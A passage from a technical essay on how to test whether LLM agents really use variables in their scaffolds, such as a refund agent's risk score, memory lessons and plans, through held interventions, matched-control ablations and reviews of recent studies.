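An agent that takes the correct new action in 60% of relevant tests but also changes its action in 25% of irrelevant ones scores 0.35 (0.60 − 0.25). Counting only the relevant tests would give 0.60 and overstate how much the agent's behaviour depends on the variable.

### Setting a value once or at every step

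Many scaffolds recompute their variables on every turn, which can erase an experimenter's edit. Suppose the refund agent spends five turns on a claim, and the experimenter changes the score from 0.9 to 0.2 before the first turn. The model reads 0.2 only on that turn, because the scaffold then recomputes the score from the same carrier record and claim history and writes 0.9 again before the second.

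Some invented rates show how much this matters. Suppose the agent has a 15% chance of escalating on each turn when the score is high and a 5% chance when it is low. If the score is high on all five turns, the agent escalates 1 − 0.85⁵ = 56% of claims at some point. If the score is low on the first turn only, it escalates 1 − 0.95 × 0.85⁴ = 50%. If the score is low on all five turns, it escalates 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%. Lowering the score on one turn therefore reduces escalation by about 5 percentage points, and lowering it on all five reduces escalation by 33, although the model is equally sensitive to the score in both experiments.

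To hold a state variable at a chosen value, the developer replaces the function that returns the variable with one that always returns that value. Overwriting the stored value is not enough if other code will write to it again. The developer should also search the notes and summaries for copies of the old value, since the model may read them on later turns.

An edit can fade even when nothing recomputes the edited value. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the logic of the first step in an agent's reasoning and let the agent write the later steps again. In a small audit of 30 reasoning traces, the agent often appeared to notice the contradiction and went back to its original answer.

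A single edit can also affect the final decision indirectly. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* notes that a step with almost no direct effect on the final decision can still have a large total effect by changing what a later step does. For example, a low score on the first turn might lead the refund agent to skip a call to the carrier, and the missing information could then determine the outcome. An experimenter who stops after one model call would miss this effect. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about agents that play games with each other, so it keeps its intervention in place while the agents generate the rest of the game.

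A one-off edit followed by a single model call is the right test of whether the model uses the value it has just read. To predict how the whole agent would behave if its scores ran lower, the developer needs to hold the scores down throughout complete runs. But a score held at 0.2 looks stranger as evidence of fraud accumulates around it.

### A protocol

A developer could test the refund agent's risk score as follows.

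1. Write the claim as a number. For example: "On claims whose facts could support either decision, changing the score from 0.9 to 0.2 lowers the escalation rate by at least 0.20." Jarmak advises choosing the smallest effect that would alter a practical decision, and doing so before seeing any results.

2. Find every place where the code writes, reads or copies the score. Draw the causal graph, and choose a point for the intervention after the scaffold writes the score and before the model reads it.

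3. Collect clear frauds, clearly honest claims and ambiguous ones. For each claim and each setting of the score, write down which action would count as following the score. Jia fixed the expected actions in this way before the model generated anything and kept them out of the prompt.

4. Decide in advance what each result will mean. The developer might call the score decorative if the 95% interval for its effect, compared with a scrambled line, lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05. It might count as influential if the whole interval is above 0.05, and as undecided if the interval crosses that line. Calling it governing is harder to support, since even 200 successes out of 200 would leave room for a failure rate of about 1.5%.

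5. Run a pilot to see how much the results vary, and use it to choose the number of claims. Jarmak cites advice to use at least 20 pilot runs. Record the model version, prompts, tools and settings, and keep them the same from then on.

6. Check that the test can restore a saved run properly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at a 5% failure rate and in 20 at a 20% rate. The snapshot had left out the position of the random number generator, and restoring it removed every difference. The developer should therefore compare a restored run with the uninterrupted original, and not only with other restored runs.

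7. Include a run in which nothing changes. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, calls this the null intervention, in which the same model simply makes the same decision again. *ReplayRCA* (2026) goes further and puts the agent's own original action through the whole restoring procedure, with five continuations, so that any effect of the restart appears in the comparison too.

8. Run the original, blank, scrambled, swapped and chosen values on the same claims, with the same seeds where possible and in random order. Add the sweep and the irrelevant cue. Run the main comparison both as a one-off edit and as a sustained setting.

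9. Read the prompts that the model actually received. This catches edits that never reached the model, scores that the scaffold recomputed, and notes that still contain the old value.

10. Report the paired differences and their intervals separately for each kind of claim, along with the results that fell short of the threshold. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) words its zero results as "indistinguishable from the factual action at the achieved sampling resolution", which leaves open an effect too small for the experiment to detect. An interval can also count against a claim without including zero. If the ambiguous claims gave an interval of 0.04 to 0.12, the score would have a real effect on the agent, but the developer's claim of at least 0.20 would be wrong.

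## Does removing a variable show that it mattered?

If removing a variable makes an agent do worse, the cause may be the missing block of text rather than the missing value.

Suppose the refund agent decides 80 of 100 ambiguous claims correctly with its risk line and 70 without it. The ablation credits the line with 10 claims. The developer then puts the line back with "####" in place of the score, and the agent gets 78 right. The 10 claims now split into two parts:

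effect of removal = effect of the block (78 − 70 = 8) + effect of the content (80 − 78 = 2)

The ablation alone would have overstated the value of the score five times over.

An ablation can also miss a variable that matters, either because a bypass makes up for the loss or because the variable corrected some decisions and spoiled about as many others.

### Matched controls

*Beyond Direct Gains* (He, Dai and colleagues) proposes a protocol for separating the effect of a block's presence from the effect of its content. In the paper, "scaffold" means a concept or hint added to a maths problem, not the program around a model, but the method applies to both. Each problem appears with no hint, a block that has only the format of a hint, a helpful hint, a plausible hint that doesn't apply, and a hint that contains a wrong fact.

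The experiment used 2,000 undergraduate problems, each in three randomised versions, to distinguish stable gains from those that depended on a particular version. Across nine settings, helpful hints beat the format-only block by an average of 1.22 points. The researchers do not treat this difference as a pure measure of what the hints' meaning contributes. One reason for caution is that the format-only block's empty heading may confuse the model, which would lower the control's score and make the real hint look better than it is.

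For the refund agent, the format-only version is the scrambled risk line, the hint that doesn't apply is a score copied from another claim, and the wrong fact is a line stating that the carrier never delivered the parcel. The last two are useful because a model that uses a variable should do worse when the variable is wrong. If the agent performs equally well with a correct score, a wrong score and "####", it is probably not using the score.

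### Past attempts and the lessons drawn from them

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied controls of this kind to agents that learn from experience while the model stays fixed. These agents store two kinds of memory. Raw experience is a step-by-step record of an earlier successful attempt. Condensed experience is a short lesson drawn from earlier attempts, such as advice to add a person's role to the search query when the results keep showing someone else.

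The study covered four frameworks. ExpeL gathers its experience before it starts work, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ReasoningBank update theirs as they go, and G-Memory serves a team of agents. Zhao and colleagues ran them with 13 models in nine environments, which included question answering, maths, household chores in a text simulation and tasks on websites. Besides removing each kind of memory entirely, they altered it in these ways:

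- Empty: the heading stays, with nothing under it.
- Shuffled (raw records only): the steps appear in random order.
- Corrupted (lessons only): random damage breaks up key words and logic.
- Irrelevant: a record from an unrelated task, or a platitude such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion."
- Filler (lessons only): strings of symbols such as "$$$ ###".

Outside knowledge-heavy question answering, the agents depended on the raw records. G-Memory, running on the open model Qwen3-235B, completed 78.4% of the 134 household tasks in the ALFWorld benchmark. Replacing its reference examples with irrelevant records lowered this to 47.8%, a loss of 41 tasks, while replacing its lessons with filler lowered it only to 77.6%, a loss of one task. On GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps of the team's own past attempts cut success from 75.4% to 47.0%, although every step was still in the prompt.

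These falls show that the agents were reading the records, but they may overstate how much the good records contributed, because a shuffled or irrelevant record gives the agent a bad example to imitate. Emptying the record of the team's own past attempts, which gives the agent nothing to imitate, lowered performance by only 6.8 points on Qwen3-235B.

ReasoningBank is the most instructive case because it stores only lessons, so the agent has no raw records to rely on instead. Zhao and colleagues tested it on four groups of tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered success in all four groups, but replacing them with corrupted lessons, irrelevant lessons or filler barely lowered it and sometimes raised it slightly. An ordinary ablation would have included only the removal, and its result could have been taken as evidence that the agent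 had learned from experience. Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models were similarly insensitive to what the lessons contained. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gain may come from the mere presence of a text block or something about its style, but they don't establish which.

Among six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones succeeded more often but were just as insensitive to changes in the lessons. In ExpeL the model writes its own lessons, so the larger models should also have had better ones to use.

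### Why the lessons had so little effect

Zhao and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that many lessons are too vague or don't fit the task. They collected WebArena tasks that ReasoningBank solved without its lessons but failed with them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on the shopping site, 45.2% of these failures came from distraction, where the agent pursued what the lessons described instead of what the user asked for. Another 32.3% came from false assumptions about the page, and 22.6% from jumping to a conclusion.

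In one of these tasks, a user asked what refund to expect for a cancelled order, including shipping. The agent had a stored lesson against opening an order's details when the total was already visible. It skipped the details and reported $2,126.32, which the model grading the run rejected as incomplete. Without the lessons, the agent opened the details of a cancelled order and reported $365.42, including $15 for shipping, which the grader accepted.

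The second proposed cause is how models process a long prompt. Zhao and colleagues used gradients to estimate how sensitive the output of several Qwen3 models was to each part of the prompt. The lessons scored low throughout the network and the raw records scored moderately, while the record of the current attempt dominated the later layers. When they corrupted the lessons or replaced them with irrelevant ones, in tests of Qwen3-32B on the household tasks, the lessons' scores stayed low and the agent's behaviour changed little. This supports the idea that recent context reduces the influence of stored advice, although the scores measure influence only approximately.

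The third is that some tasks don't require any memory. Zhao and colleagues ran ExpeL with Qwen3-32B on 100 questions from each of two question-answering sets. With its memory intact, the agent answered 62 correctly on the first set and 48 on the second. Under the seven alterations, it scored 63 to 65 on the first and 43 to 47 on the second, and altering the raw records had no more effect than altering the lessons. The model could apparently answer from what it had learned in training, which no edit to the prompt can prevent.

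The cancelled order complicates the claim that agents ignore their lessons, because a lesson did change what that agent did, and the agent failed the task. Zhao and colleagues define faithful use by whether behaviour changes, but their main results are success rates, which can stay the same while individual decisions change. If lessons turned 8 failures in 100 tasks into successes and 7 successes into failures, replacing them with filler would lower the success rate by only one percentage point, although 15 outcomes had depended on them. A task-by-task comparison would reveal those 15.

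On 100 questions from the HotpotQA benchmark, ExpeL with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53 with its lessons intact and between 47 and 56 with altered ones. With a sample this small, a score near 50 has a standard error of about 5 points, so the lessons' content could have added nothing or several points. The study gives good reason to doubt that the content of condensed lessons contributes much to average success, but it doesn't show that the content never affects an action.

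### Plans in coding agents

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examines similar questions about plans, using 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold for fixing reported bugs in real software. The runs used GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. SWE-agent's standard plan is advisory text in the system prompt. Its steps are to navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch.

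The eight settings were the standard plan, no plan, the plan without reproduction, the plan without validation, the plan with extra runs of existing tests, the plan with a closing summary, the plan with patching moved ahead of reproduction, and the standard plan repeated every five steps. Liu and colleagues scored how closely each run matched its plan:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

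- Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run.
- Order is the largest number of phases whose first appearances follow the planned sequence, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- Fidelity is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases that appear in the plan or the run.

An agent that navigates, patches and submits has a coverage of 2/4, an order of 2/4 and a fidelity of 1, so its compliance is the cube root of their product, or about 0.63. An agent that carries out all four phases but reproduces the bug before navigating has an order of 3/4 and a compliance of about 0.91.

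A high compliance score shows only that the run matched the plan, which may not have caused the match. The compliance scores of Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 would not have predicted the effect of removing the plan. Devstral-small still mostly navigated, reproduced, patched and validated without a plan, presumably because it had learned that routine in training. DeepSeek-R1 complied poorly with the standard plan, but it succeeded substantially less often without the plan.

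Removing the plan lowered the success rate of all four models. Overall, an incomplete plan was worse than no plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced the bug less consistently when the plan omitted the reproduction phase than when they had no plan. This is evidence that the plan's content affected their behaviour, and a test that only deleted the whole plan would have missed that evidence.

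An ablation can be misleading, as it was for DeepSeek-R1. After Liu and colleagues removed the reproduction phase from the plan, the model produced malformed tool calls in 349 of 497 tasks, writing them as plain text that the scaffold couldn't run. Adding a harmless summary phase led to tool-calling failures in 413 tasks. The drop in success after removing the reproduction phase is therefore weak evidence about whether the agent needed to reproduce bugs, since a small edit to the prompt had disrupted its ability to use tools.

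Moving a phase is a cleaner test than deleting one because nearly all the text stays in the prompt. Devstral-small mostly kept its old routine despite the new plan, reproducing bugs before patching. On the tasks it solved, its order score was 0.75, compared with 0.99 when the scaffold repeated the standard plan. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from navigating to patching, as the new plan specified, but it tended to do that without a plan too. It solved 196 tasks with the new order and 191 with the standard one. When Liu and colleagues kept only the tasks whose results were stable across repeated runs, its success rates were 38% and 38.3%, respectively.

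The refund agent's priorities are also an ordered list, so a developer could test them the same way, by swapping the positions of "avoid paying false claims" and "keep the customer" without changing the wording. Devstral-small's behaviour suggests that such a swap may have little effect on a model with a settled routine. But a shop's priorities are probably less familiar to a model than the usual steps for fixing a bug, so its routine may be less settled.

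Repeating the plan every five steps improved success for all four models, but compliance rose for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others. The reminders may therefore have helped without making agents follow the phases more closely, perhaps by drawing the model back to the task. Repeating a neutral message every five steps would test this. None of the eight settings included such a message or replaced the plan with filler, so the study doesn't show how much of the plan's benefit came from its content.

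As with the lessons, removing the plan helped on some tasks and hurt on others, which the averages hid. Without a plan, each model solved between 11 and 34 tasks that it had failed with one. Most of these differences were due to chance, and only 4 to 16 per model remained after repeated runs. In the cases Liu and colleagues inspected, the plan had led the agent to write a faulty test for the bug, and the agent then spent the run trying to pass that test.

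### A robot's memory

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies*, found much larger effects in a system that controls a simulated robot arm. Its scaffold records facts that the camera no longer shows, such as which cover hides which cube, how many swings the arm has made, and what route a demonstration followed. With this memory, the robot succeeded in 67.17% of attempts across 16 tasks, compared with 44.51% for the best earlier method that wasn't given the correct subgoals.

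The ablations are informative because Zhang and colleagues worked out which tasks needed each piece of state before they pooled the results. The remaining tasks served as negative controls, where removing the state should make no difference. The table gives the change in success rate in percentage points.

| State removed | Tasks that need it | All other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Route shown in a demonstration | −68.0 | −3.4 |
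| Count of completed swings | −62.0 | −1.2 |
| Which cover hides which cube, tracked live | −53.0 | +0.9 |
| Which object a demonstration used | −44.7 | −0.9 |
| Which cover hides which cube, seen in a demonstration | −28.0 | −2.1 |

If removing a piece of state had damaged the system in general, as the edited plans did with DeepSeek-R1, success on the other tasks would have fallen too. Removing the route lowered average success across all 16 tasks by 11.5 points, which could be mistaken for a moderate loss on every task, but most of the drop came from two tasks.

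The study also found that the scaffold maintained some state for no benefit. In two object-placement tasks, it wrote notes about the demonstration in 92% to 96% of attempts but never read them. Removing the notes made no difference in either task. A developer who saw only the log of memory updates might have thought the notes were important.

This memory mattered so much more than the written lessons partly because the benchmark's designers chose tasks in which the current view isn't enough to determine what to do next, so the robot has little chance of bypassing the memory. Another reason is that code inserts the remembered value directly into the instruction for the arm, for example by replacing the coordinates of the wrong container with those of the right one. This makes the memory more like an enforced variable than a line of text that a model may ignore. The loss of a text block is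 also unlikely to have caused the fall, because the code passes on the original instruction in its usual form when it finds no relevant memory.

Each ablation used one random seed, so the smaller differences are weaker evidence. Two versions of the system that should have behaved identically disagreed on 11.9% of individual attempts, although their averages differed by only 0.42 points. Removing the route also appeared to lower the score by 16 points on a task where the scaffold never stored one. Chance could produce a drop of that size on one task, but it is very unlikely to produce a drop of 60 points or more.

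### Probabilities in a written memory

In *Belief Memory* (2026), Liao, Wang and colleagues studied a memory that reaches the model as text. Suppose a tool times out several times. An ordinary memory might record that the tool is broken, after which the agent never tries it again and never discovers the mistake. Liao and colleagues' system, BeliefMem, stores both "broken" and "temporarily overloaded", each with a probability. When new evidence supports a conclusion, code updates its probability p using the strength of the evidence, e:

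new p = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − e), up to a maximum of 0.99

A conclusion with confidence 0.7 rises to 0.85 when it receives evidence of strength e = 0.5. The model itself estimates e, and Liao and colleagues describe the stored numbers as confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities.

BeliefMem was tested on ALFWorld and on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. The LoCoMo score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer.

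| What the agent sees | ALFWorld success (%) | LoCoMo score |
|---|---|---|
| All conclusions, with probabilities | 59.88 | 42.38 |
| All conclusions, without probabilities | 51.77 | 28.50 |
| Only the most likely conclusion | 28.71 | 22.58 |

The ablation that lowered the ALFWorld score from 59.88% to 28.71% removed both the probabilities and the alternative conclusions, so the drop does not show how much the probabilities mattered on their own. Hiding only the probabilities lowered the score by 8.11 points, and removing the alternatives as well lowered it by another 23.06. On LoCoMo, the probabilities accounted for most of the drop, 13.88 of 19.80 points. This fits the tasks, since a question about a conversation often requires choosing between conflicting statements, whereas an agent in a simulated house can try one possibility and then another.

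Hiding the probabilities comes closer to testing content than deleting a whole memory does, because most of the text stays in place. The ALFWorld result is not very precise. With 274 attempts per condition, and assuming the two sets of runs are independent, the 95% interval for the 8.11-point difference is about 0 to 16 points.

The version with a single conclusion may also be an unfairly weak baseline. It scored 28.71%, while Mem0, a separate system that Liao and colleagues also class as storing single conclusions, scored 39.81%, though Mem0 had twice as many past attempts to draw on. Part of the loss may therefore come from removing a central part of a system designed around it. The ablations also do not show whether changing a probability from 0.9 to 0.3 would change what the agent does.

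### Mood in a simulated town

In Sentipolis, the social simulation that gives each character three numbers for mood, Fu and colleagues removed four parts one at a time. They used one model, Kimi K2, and had another model rate the characters' behaviour, mostly on scales from 0 to 10. Removing mood from memory and text generation lowered the rating for emotional continuity by 1.72. Stopping moods from fading lowered believability by 1.22 and communication by 1.11. The direction of these changes comes from the paper's discussion, because its table caption defines the differences in two incompatible ways.

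Fu and colleagues also tried replacing the written description of a character's mood with the three raw numbers. Continuity fell by 1.94, slightly more than when they removed the mood altogether. The mood's values were still in the prompt, so the loss came from how the scaffold expressed them. The written description also drew on the character's profile and memories, which may have helped independently of mood.

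Fu and colleagues argue that the effects are too selective to come from adding structured text in general. Removing the mood reduced continuity but raised the ratings for empathy, appropriateness and obeying social rules. This resembles the negative controls in the robot study, except that Fu and colleagues don't report having predicted which ratings would change. Giving each character another character's mood would be a more direct test, because it would change the description's relevance but keep it vivid and about the same length.

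### Removing one part at a time

These studies mostly removed or altered one component at a time, which can hide the effect of a variable whose information also appears elsewhere. Suppose the refund agent's prompt contains both the risk line and an internal note that calls the claim suspicious. Out of 100 suspicious claims, the agent escalates 90 if it sees the line, the note or both, and 40 if it sees neither. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a developer might conclude that both are useless and delete them. Then 50 suspicious claims would no longer reach an employee.

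Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit by averaging each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. The risk line adds 50 escalations if it comes first and none if it comes second, so its value is 25. The note's value is also 25, and the two values account for all 50 escalations. Calculating these values requires results for every combination of parts.

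Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran such a factorial study on five common components, which give 32 possible combinations: planning instructions, tools, a working memory, structured reasoning and a prompt to reflect after each step. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the agent with tools alone averaged 0.233 over ten seeds on HotpotQA, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the agent with all five components averaged 0.177. On a set of school maths problems, removing planning from the full agent raised accuracy from 0.24 to 0.42 in a single run.

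A component's effect also depended on which other components were present. In the first HotpotQA run, adding reflection to an agent with tools lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.212, but adding it to an agent with tools and structured reasoning raised the score from 0.217 to 0.271. Ablating reflection would therefore have made it look harmful in the first agent and helpful in the second. Over ten seeds, reflection still lowered the first agent's score, from 0.233 to 0.193, but raised the second's only from 0.215 to 0.220, so chance accounts for part of the apparent reversal.

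Interactions may also be less common than these examples suggest. A formula that gave each component a fixed contribution explained 91.6% of the variation among the 32 HotpotQA scores. Adding terms for pairs of components made the formula worse at predicting scores for combinations not used to fit it. Liu concludes that developers can assess components independently.

That conclusion is safer for large components than for small ones. Tools accounted for 70% of the total size of the Shapley values, so the formula fits well mainly because agents with tools did far better than agents without them. The formula could still be wrong about whether reflection helps in a particular agent. A single line such as a risk score is more likely to have a small effect, like reflection, than a large one, like tools.

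Results can also change with the model. Adding reflection to tools raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441 on Llama 3.1 70B but lowered it on the 8B model. On Claude Haiku 4.5, every configuration Liu tested scored between 0.395 and 0.398. A developer who replaces the model behind an agent can't assume that ablation results from the old model still apply.

Testing the refund agent with all four combinations of the risk line and the note, each present or absent, would show whether one can substitute for the other. A scaffold with ten such variables has 1,024 combinations, which is usually too many to test. The developer can instead start by removing, as a group, the variables that carry the same information.

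## Do actions follow when the value is changed?

An experimenter who edits a variable instead of removing it has to know what the agent should do with the new value. If the refund agent's risk score drops from 0.9 to 0.5, it could reasonably pay or escalate, so neither action would show whether it had used the score. Two studies avoided this problem by using tasks in which each value has exactly one correct consequence. Models often failed to follow the edit in Somov and colleagues' study, but they followed the decisive field almost every time in Jia's.

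### Edited checklists, queries and traces

Somov and colleagues chose four tasks in which the model first writes an intermediate structure and a fixed rule then turns that structure into the answer:

- Grading chemistry answers (the RiceChem dataset, 1,233 cases). The model marks each item of a rubric true or false, and the grade is the number of items marked true.
- Checking claims (AVeriTeC, 178 cases). The model answers yes-or-no questions about the evidence, and these answers determine whether the claim is supported or refuted.
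- Checking statements against tables (TabFact, 1,252 cases). The model writes a small database query, and the result of the query is the answer.
- Predicting what a program returns (CRUXEval, 788 cases). The model writes a trace, which lists the value of each variable line by line.

The 12 models came from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families and had between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters. Each model first wrote its own structure and answer. The researchers then edited the structure, put it back as if the model had written it, and asked for the final answer again, leaving the original input in the prompt. The model had to answer immediately after the edited structure, so it couldn't first reason about the change, which many agents could do.

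If the model's structure was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the right one (a "correction"). If it was right, they introduced an error that implied a different answer (a "counterfactual edit").

In one chemistry question, students had to explain why each successive electron takes more energy to remove from silicon. Qwen-3 8B marked seven of the eight rubric items true for one student and gave a grade of 7. The researchers changed one of the true items to false, and the model lowered its grade to 6. For a weaker student, the model marked four items true but gave a 6. According to the paper, this checklist supported a 6, but the grading rule gives a 4. When the researchers replaced the checklist with the correct one, which had two true items, the model gave a 2.

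Let C be the fixed rule, m the model's structure and y its answer, with m′ and y′ for the structure and answer after the edit. Then:

- consistency before the edit = share of cases in which C(m) = y
- consistency after the edit = share of cases in which C(m′) = y′
- strong consistency = share of cases in which both are true
- gap = consistency before the edit − strong consistency

The first student's case counts towards all three kinds of consistency, and the second student's counts only towards consistency after the edit. The gap counts the cases in which the model looked as if it was using its structure until someone changed it. Averaged over the 12 models, the results in percent were:

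| Task | Before the edit | After the edit | Both | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading with a rubric | 63 | 58 | 46 | 18 |
| Checking claims | 70 | 55 | 46 | 24 |
| Checking statements against tables | 29 | 48 | 22 | 7 |
| Predicting a program's output | 46 | 30 | 23 | 24 |

These gaps were calculated before rounding. Somov and colleagues report an average gap of about 18 to 23 points on the three tasks other than table-checking, which matches the averages for the 11 smaller models. On table-checking, the models' answers matched their own queries in only 29% of cases to begin with, so there was little consistency to lose, and the small gap is not a sign of reliability.

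Most models followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The researchers corrected only structures the model had got wrong, so those cases were probably harder. The lower rate for corrections is discouraging for anyone who wants to supervise an agent by fixing its notes, since most of their edits will be corrections.

### Handing the last step to a tool

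A model might miss the new grade because it ignored the edited rubric or because it miscounted the true items. Somov and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by giving eight of the models a tool that applied the fixed rule. On the grading task, the model only had to pass the tool a list such as [True, False, True], and the tool computed the grade. On the programming task, the model passed it the whole trace.

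The gap fell below 3 points for most combinations of model and task. The main exceptions were small models on the grading task, where Gemma-2 2B still had a gap of 26 points and Falcon-3 3B had a gap of 18. The size of the improvement on claim-checking is uncertain because the paper gives Qwen-3 8B's gap without the tool as 63 points in this comparison but 41 in its main results.

Somov and colleagues conclude that most of the failures came from difficulty applying the rule. But they conclude that on the programming task, the large Qwen models had been bypassing the trace and that the tool prevented this. The fall in the gap doesn't show which explanation is right, because the tool would remove either problem.

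The tool test measures whether the model copies the edited structure into the call. The model sees the edited checklist, followed by the start of a tool call, and has to write the same values again. It can do this without using them to make any judgement. A similar refund agent would read "risk: 0.2" in its prompt and pass 0.2 to a function that decides whether to pay. The payment would depend on the score because code made the decision. This supports the case for letting code make such decisions, but it is little evidence of whether the model would have used the score when deciding for itself.

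Mistakes in the structure also carry through the tool to the answer. With the tool, average accuracy fell from 49% to 28% on tables, from 59% to 50% on claims and from 40% to 30% on programs, but barely changed on grading. A model that answers directly can sometimes reach the right answer despite an error in its own trace, but a tool that reads only the trace can't. Some of the loss may also have come from badly formed tool calls.

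Two other tests would separate ignoring from miscounting more cleanly. One is to delete the student's answer and leave only the edited rubric. If the model then gives the right grade, it can apply the rule, and the student's answer must have been distracting it from the rubric. The other is to look at the model's wrong answers. After an edit that lowers the correct grade from 7 to 6, a grade of 7 suggests that the model ignored the edit, and a grade of 5 suggests that it miscounted. This test doesn't work for claim-checking, where only one wrong verdict is possible.

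### Telling or training a model to follow the structure

The standard prompts don't mention that anyone might edit the structure. When the rubric contradicts the student's answer, a model could reasonably treat the rubric as wrong. Somov and colleagues therefore tried two stronger prompts. In one, they warned that the structure might have been altered and told the model to give it priority over the original input. In the other, they called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the model to follow it even against common sense.

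The stronger wording had mixed effects on the two 8-billion-parameter models that the paper discusses most. It raised Qwen-3 8B's strong consistency on grading from 52% to 63% but lowered it on claims from 31% to 21%. Llama-3.1 8B's strong consistency fell from 27% to 17% on grading and rose from 26% to 35% on claims.

Larger models often responded better than the paper's summary of "limited" improvement suggests. On claims, the strongest prompt raised Qwen-3 32B from 50% to 76% and Llama-3.1 70B from 59% to 75%, but their accuracy on the task fell from 72% to 58% and from 75% to 70%, respectively. On programs, the largest Qwen model stayed at about 15% with every prompt. The same model's accuracy on claims dropped from 40% to zero under the strongest prompt, more likely because the scoring program could no longer read the format of its answers than because it ignored the checklist. A model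 that ignored the checklist would still get many two-way verdicts right.

The researchers also trained the two 8-billion-parameter models with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses to make a model more likely to produce the preferred one. In each pair, the preferred response followed the edited structure and the other kept the old answer. Qwen-3 8B's strong consistency on grading rose from 52% to 73%, a much larger gain than the prompts produced.

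But its consistency before the edit rose too, from 63% to 86%, so the gap widened from 11 points to 13. Among cases that were consistent before the edit, the share that also followed the edit rose only from 83% to 85% after training. The model had become better at matching its grades to its rubrics in general, but only slightly more responsive to edits. On claims, the gap widened from 41 points to 64. Training made the model much more accurate (92%, up from 63%) and more consistent with its own checklists, but no more likely to change its verdict when the checklist changed. A developer who measured only accuracy and ordinary consistency would have concluded that the training had worked.

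### Fields that settle the action

Jia tested whether actions follow a field when the rest of the prompt gives little help. In the main benchmark, the model had to choose one of six actions: option A, option B, veto, defer, recall an earlier commitment, or mark the output as invalid. Jia fixed the expected action for each case beforehand and hid it from the model. The score, described earlier, is the rate of correct new actions minus the rate of needless changes.

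Jia calculated it separately for reasons, memories, vetoes and the agent's stored description of itself. The comparison covered 57,816 scored records from seven collections of prompts. In every collection, an agent with all of these fields scored at least 0.83 higher on the combined score than a more random agent without them. Jia acknowledges that this comparison is lopsided, because the second agent lacked information the first had.

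The more useful comparisons removed the decisive information in different ways. Jia ran them on Mistral 7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, with three scaffolds and 20 families of tasks, for a total of 240 combinations. The strict removal in the last row covered only the 60 combinations that used Qwen2.5-32B.

| Comparison with the full state | Combinations in which the full state did better | Average advantage in accuracy |
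|---|---|---|
| No state fields | 238 of 240 | 0.550 |
| Actions drawn in their usual proportions, without seeing the case's state | 236 of 240 | 0.593 |
| Scrambled: decisive context from another case | 240 of 240 | 0.895 |
| Ordinary removal of the decisive field | 193 of 240 | 0.041 |
| Strict removal of the decisive field | 60 of 60 | 0.961 |

With strict removal, accuracy fell from 0.998 to 0.037. This is well below chance, so the model probably defaulted to an action that was usually wrong. Ordinary removal lowered accuracy by only 0.041, presumably because the model could still infer most of the field's contents from the remaining context.

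Scrambling did more damage than removing all the fields, which suggests that the models were acting on the wrong field, not just missing the right one. A smaller experiment confirmed this for two commercial models. Given a field from another case, gpt-5.4-mini took the action in that field 95.8% of the time and qwen3-max took it 53.3% of the time. Both models were right every time when given only the correct decisive field, and 3.3% of the time when given only the surrounding context.

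The weakness of this experiment is that the wording of the fields gives away the correct action. One example reads "calibrated task evidence selects ACT_B", where ACT_B is the code for the correct action. Another says that a hard constraint "requires ACT_VETO". Jia checked the 240 prompts that showed only the decisive field and found that the field displayed the correct action in all of them. The expected answer was hidden only in the sense that the prompt didn't label it as the scoring target. For the refund agent, the equivalent line would be "risk assessment: this case requires ESCALATE" instead of "risk: 0.9". The model can follow the first line by obeying an instruction, but to follow the second it has to work out what a high risk implies and weigh that against everything else in the prompt.

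Jia also tested a small code check that deferred the decision if the field's case didn't match the current one. With this check, the rate at which either model's final action followed a scrambled field fell to 3.3%, without another model call. Again, the improvement came from code, not from a change in how the model read its state.

### Predicting success on real bug reports

The state-binding score was also a useful predictor on a more realistic task. Jia gave six models 300 real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite and asked which files needed changing. A model succeeded if one of its top three suggestions was correct and it broke none of a list of rules, such as a ban on naming files that didn't exist.

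The measure of prediction was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the model, the repository, the search results, the model's stated confidence and several other features had an AUC of 0.873. Adding the state-binding score raised it to 0.935, an improvement of 0.062 with a 95% interval whose lower end was 0.025.

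Part of this gain may be built into the measurements. The rules for success forbade following a scrambled state, which is also part of what poor state binding means. The binding score came from extra runs on the same bug reports, so it may reflect which reports were easy. The result also concerns only finding the right file, not fixing the bug. When Jia ran 100 of the models' proposed fixes, two for each of 50 reports, through the official tests, only one passed.

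A model whose file choices respond to the relevant state is more likely to choose well. This makes a score of that responsiveness useful for deciding which of an agent's answers to trust, but the correlation doesn't show that making an agent more responsive to its state would improve its answers.

### Does a bypass explain the difference?

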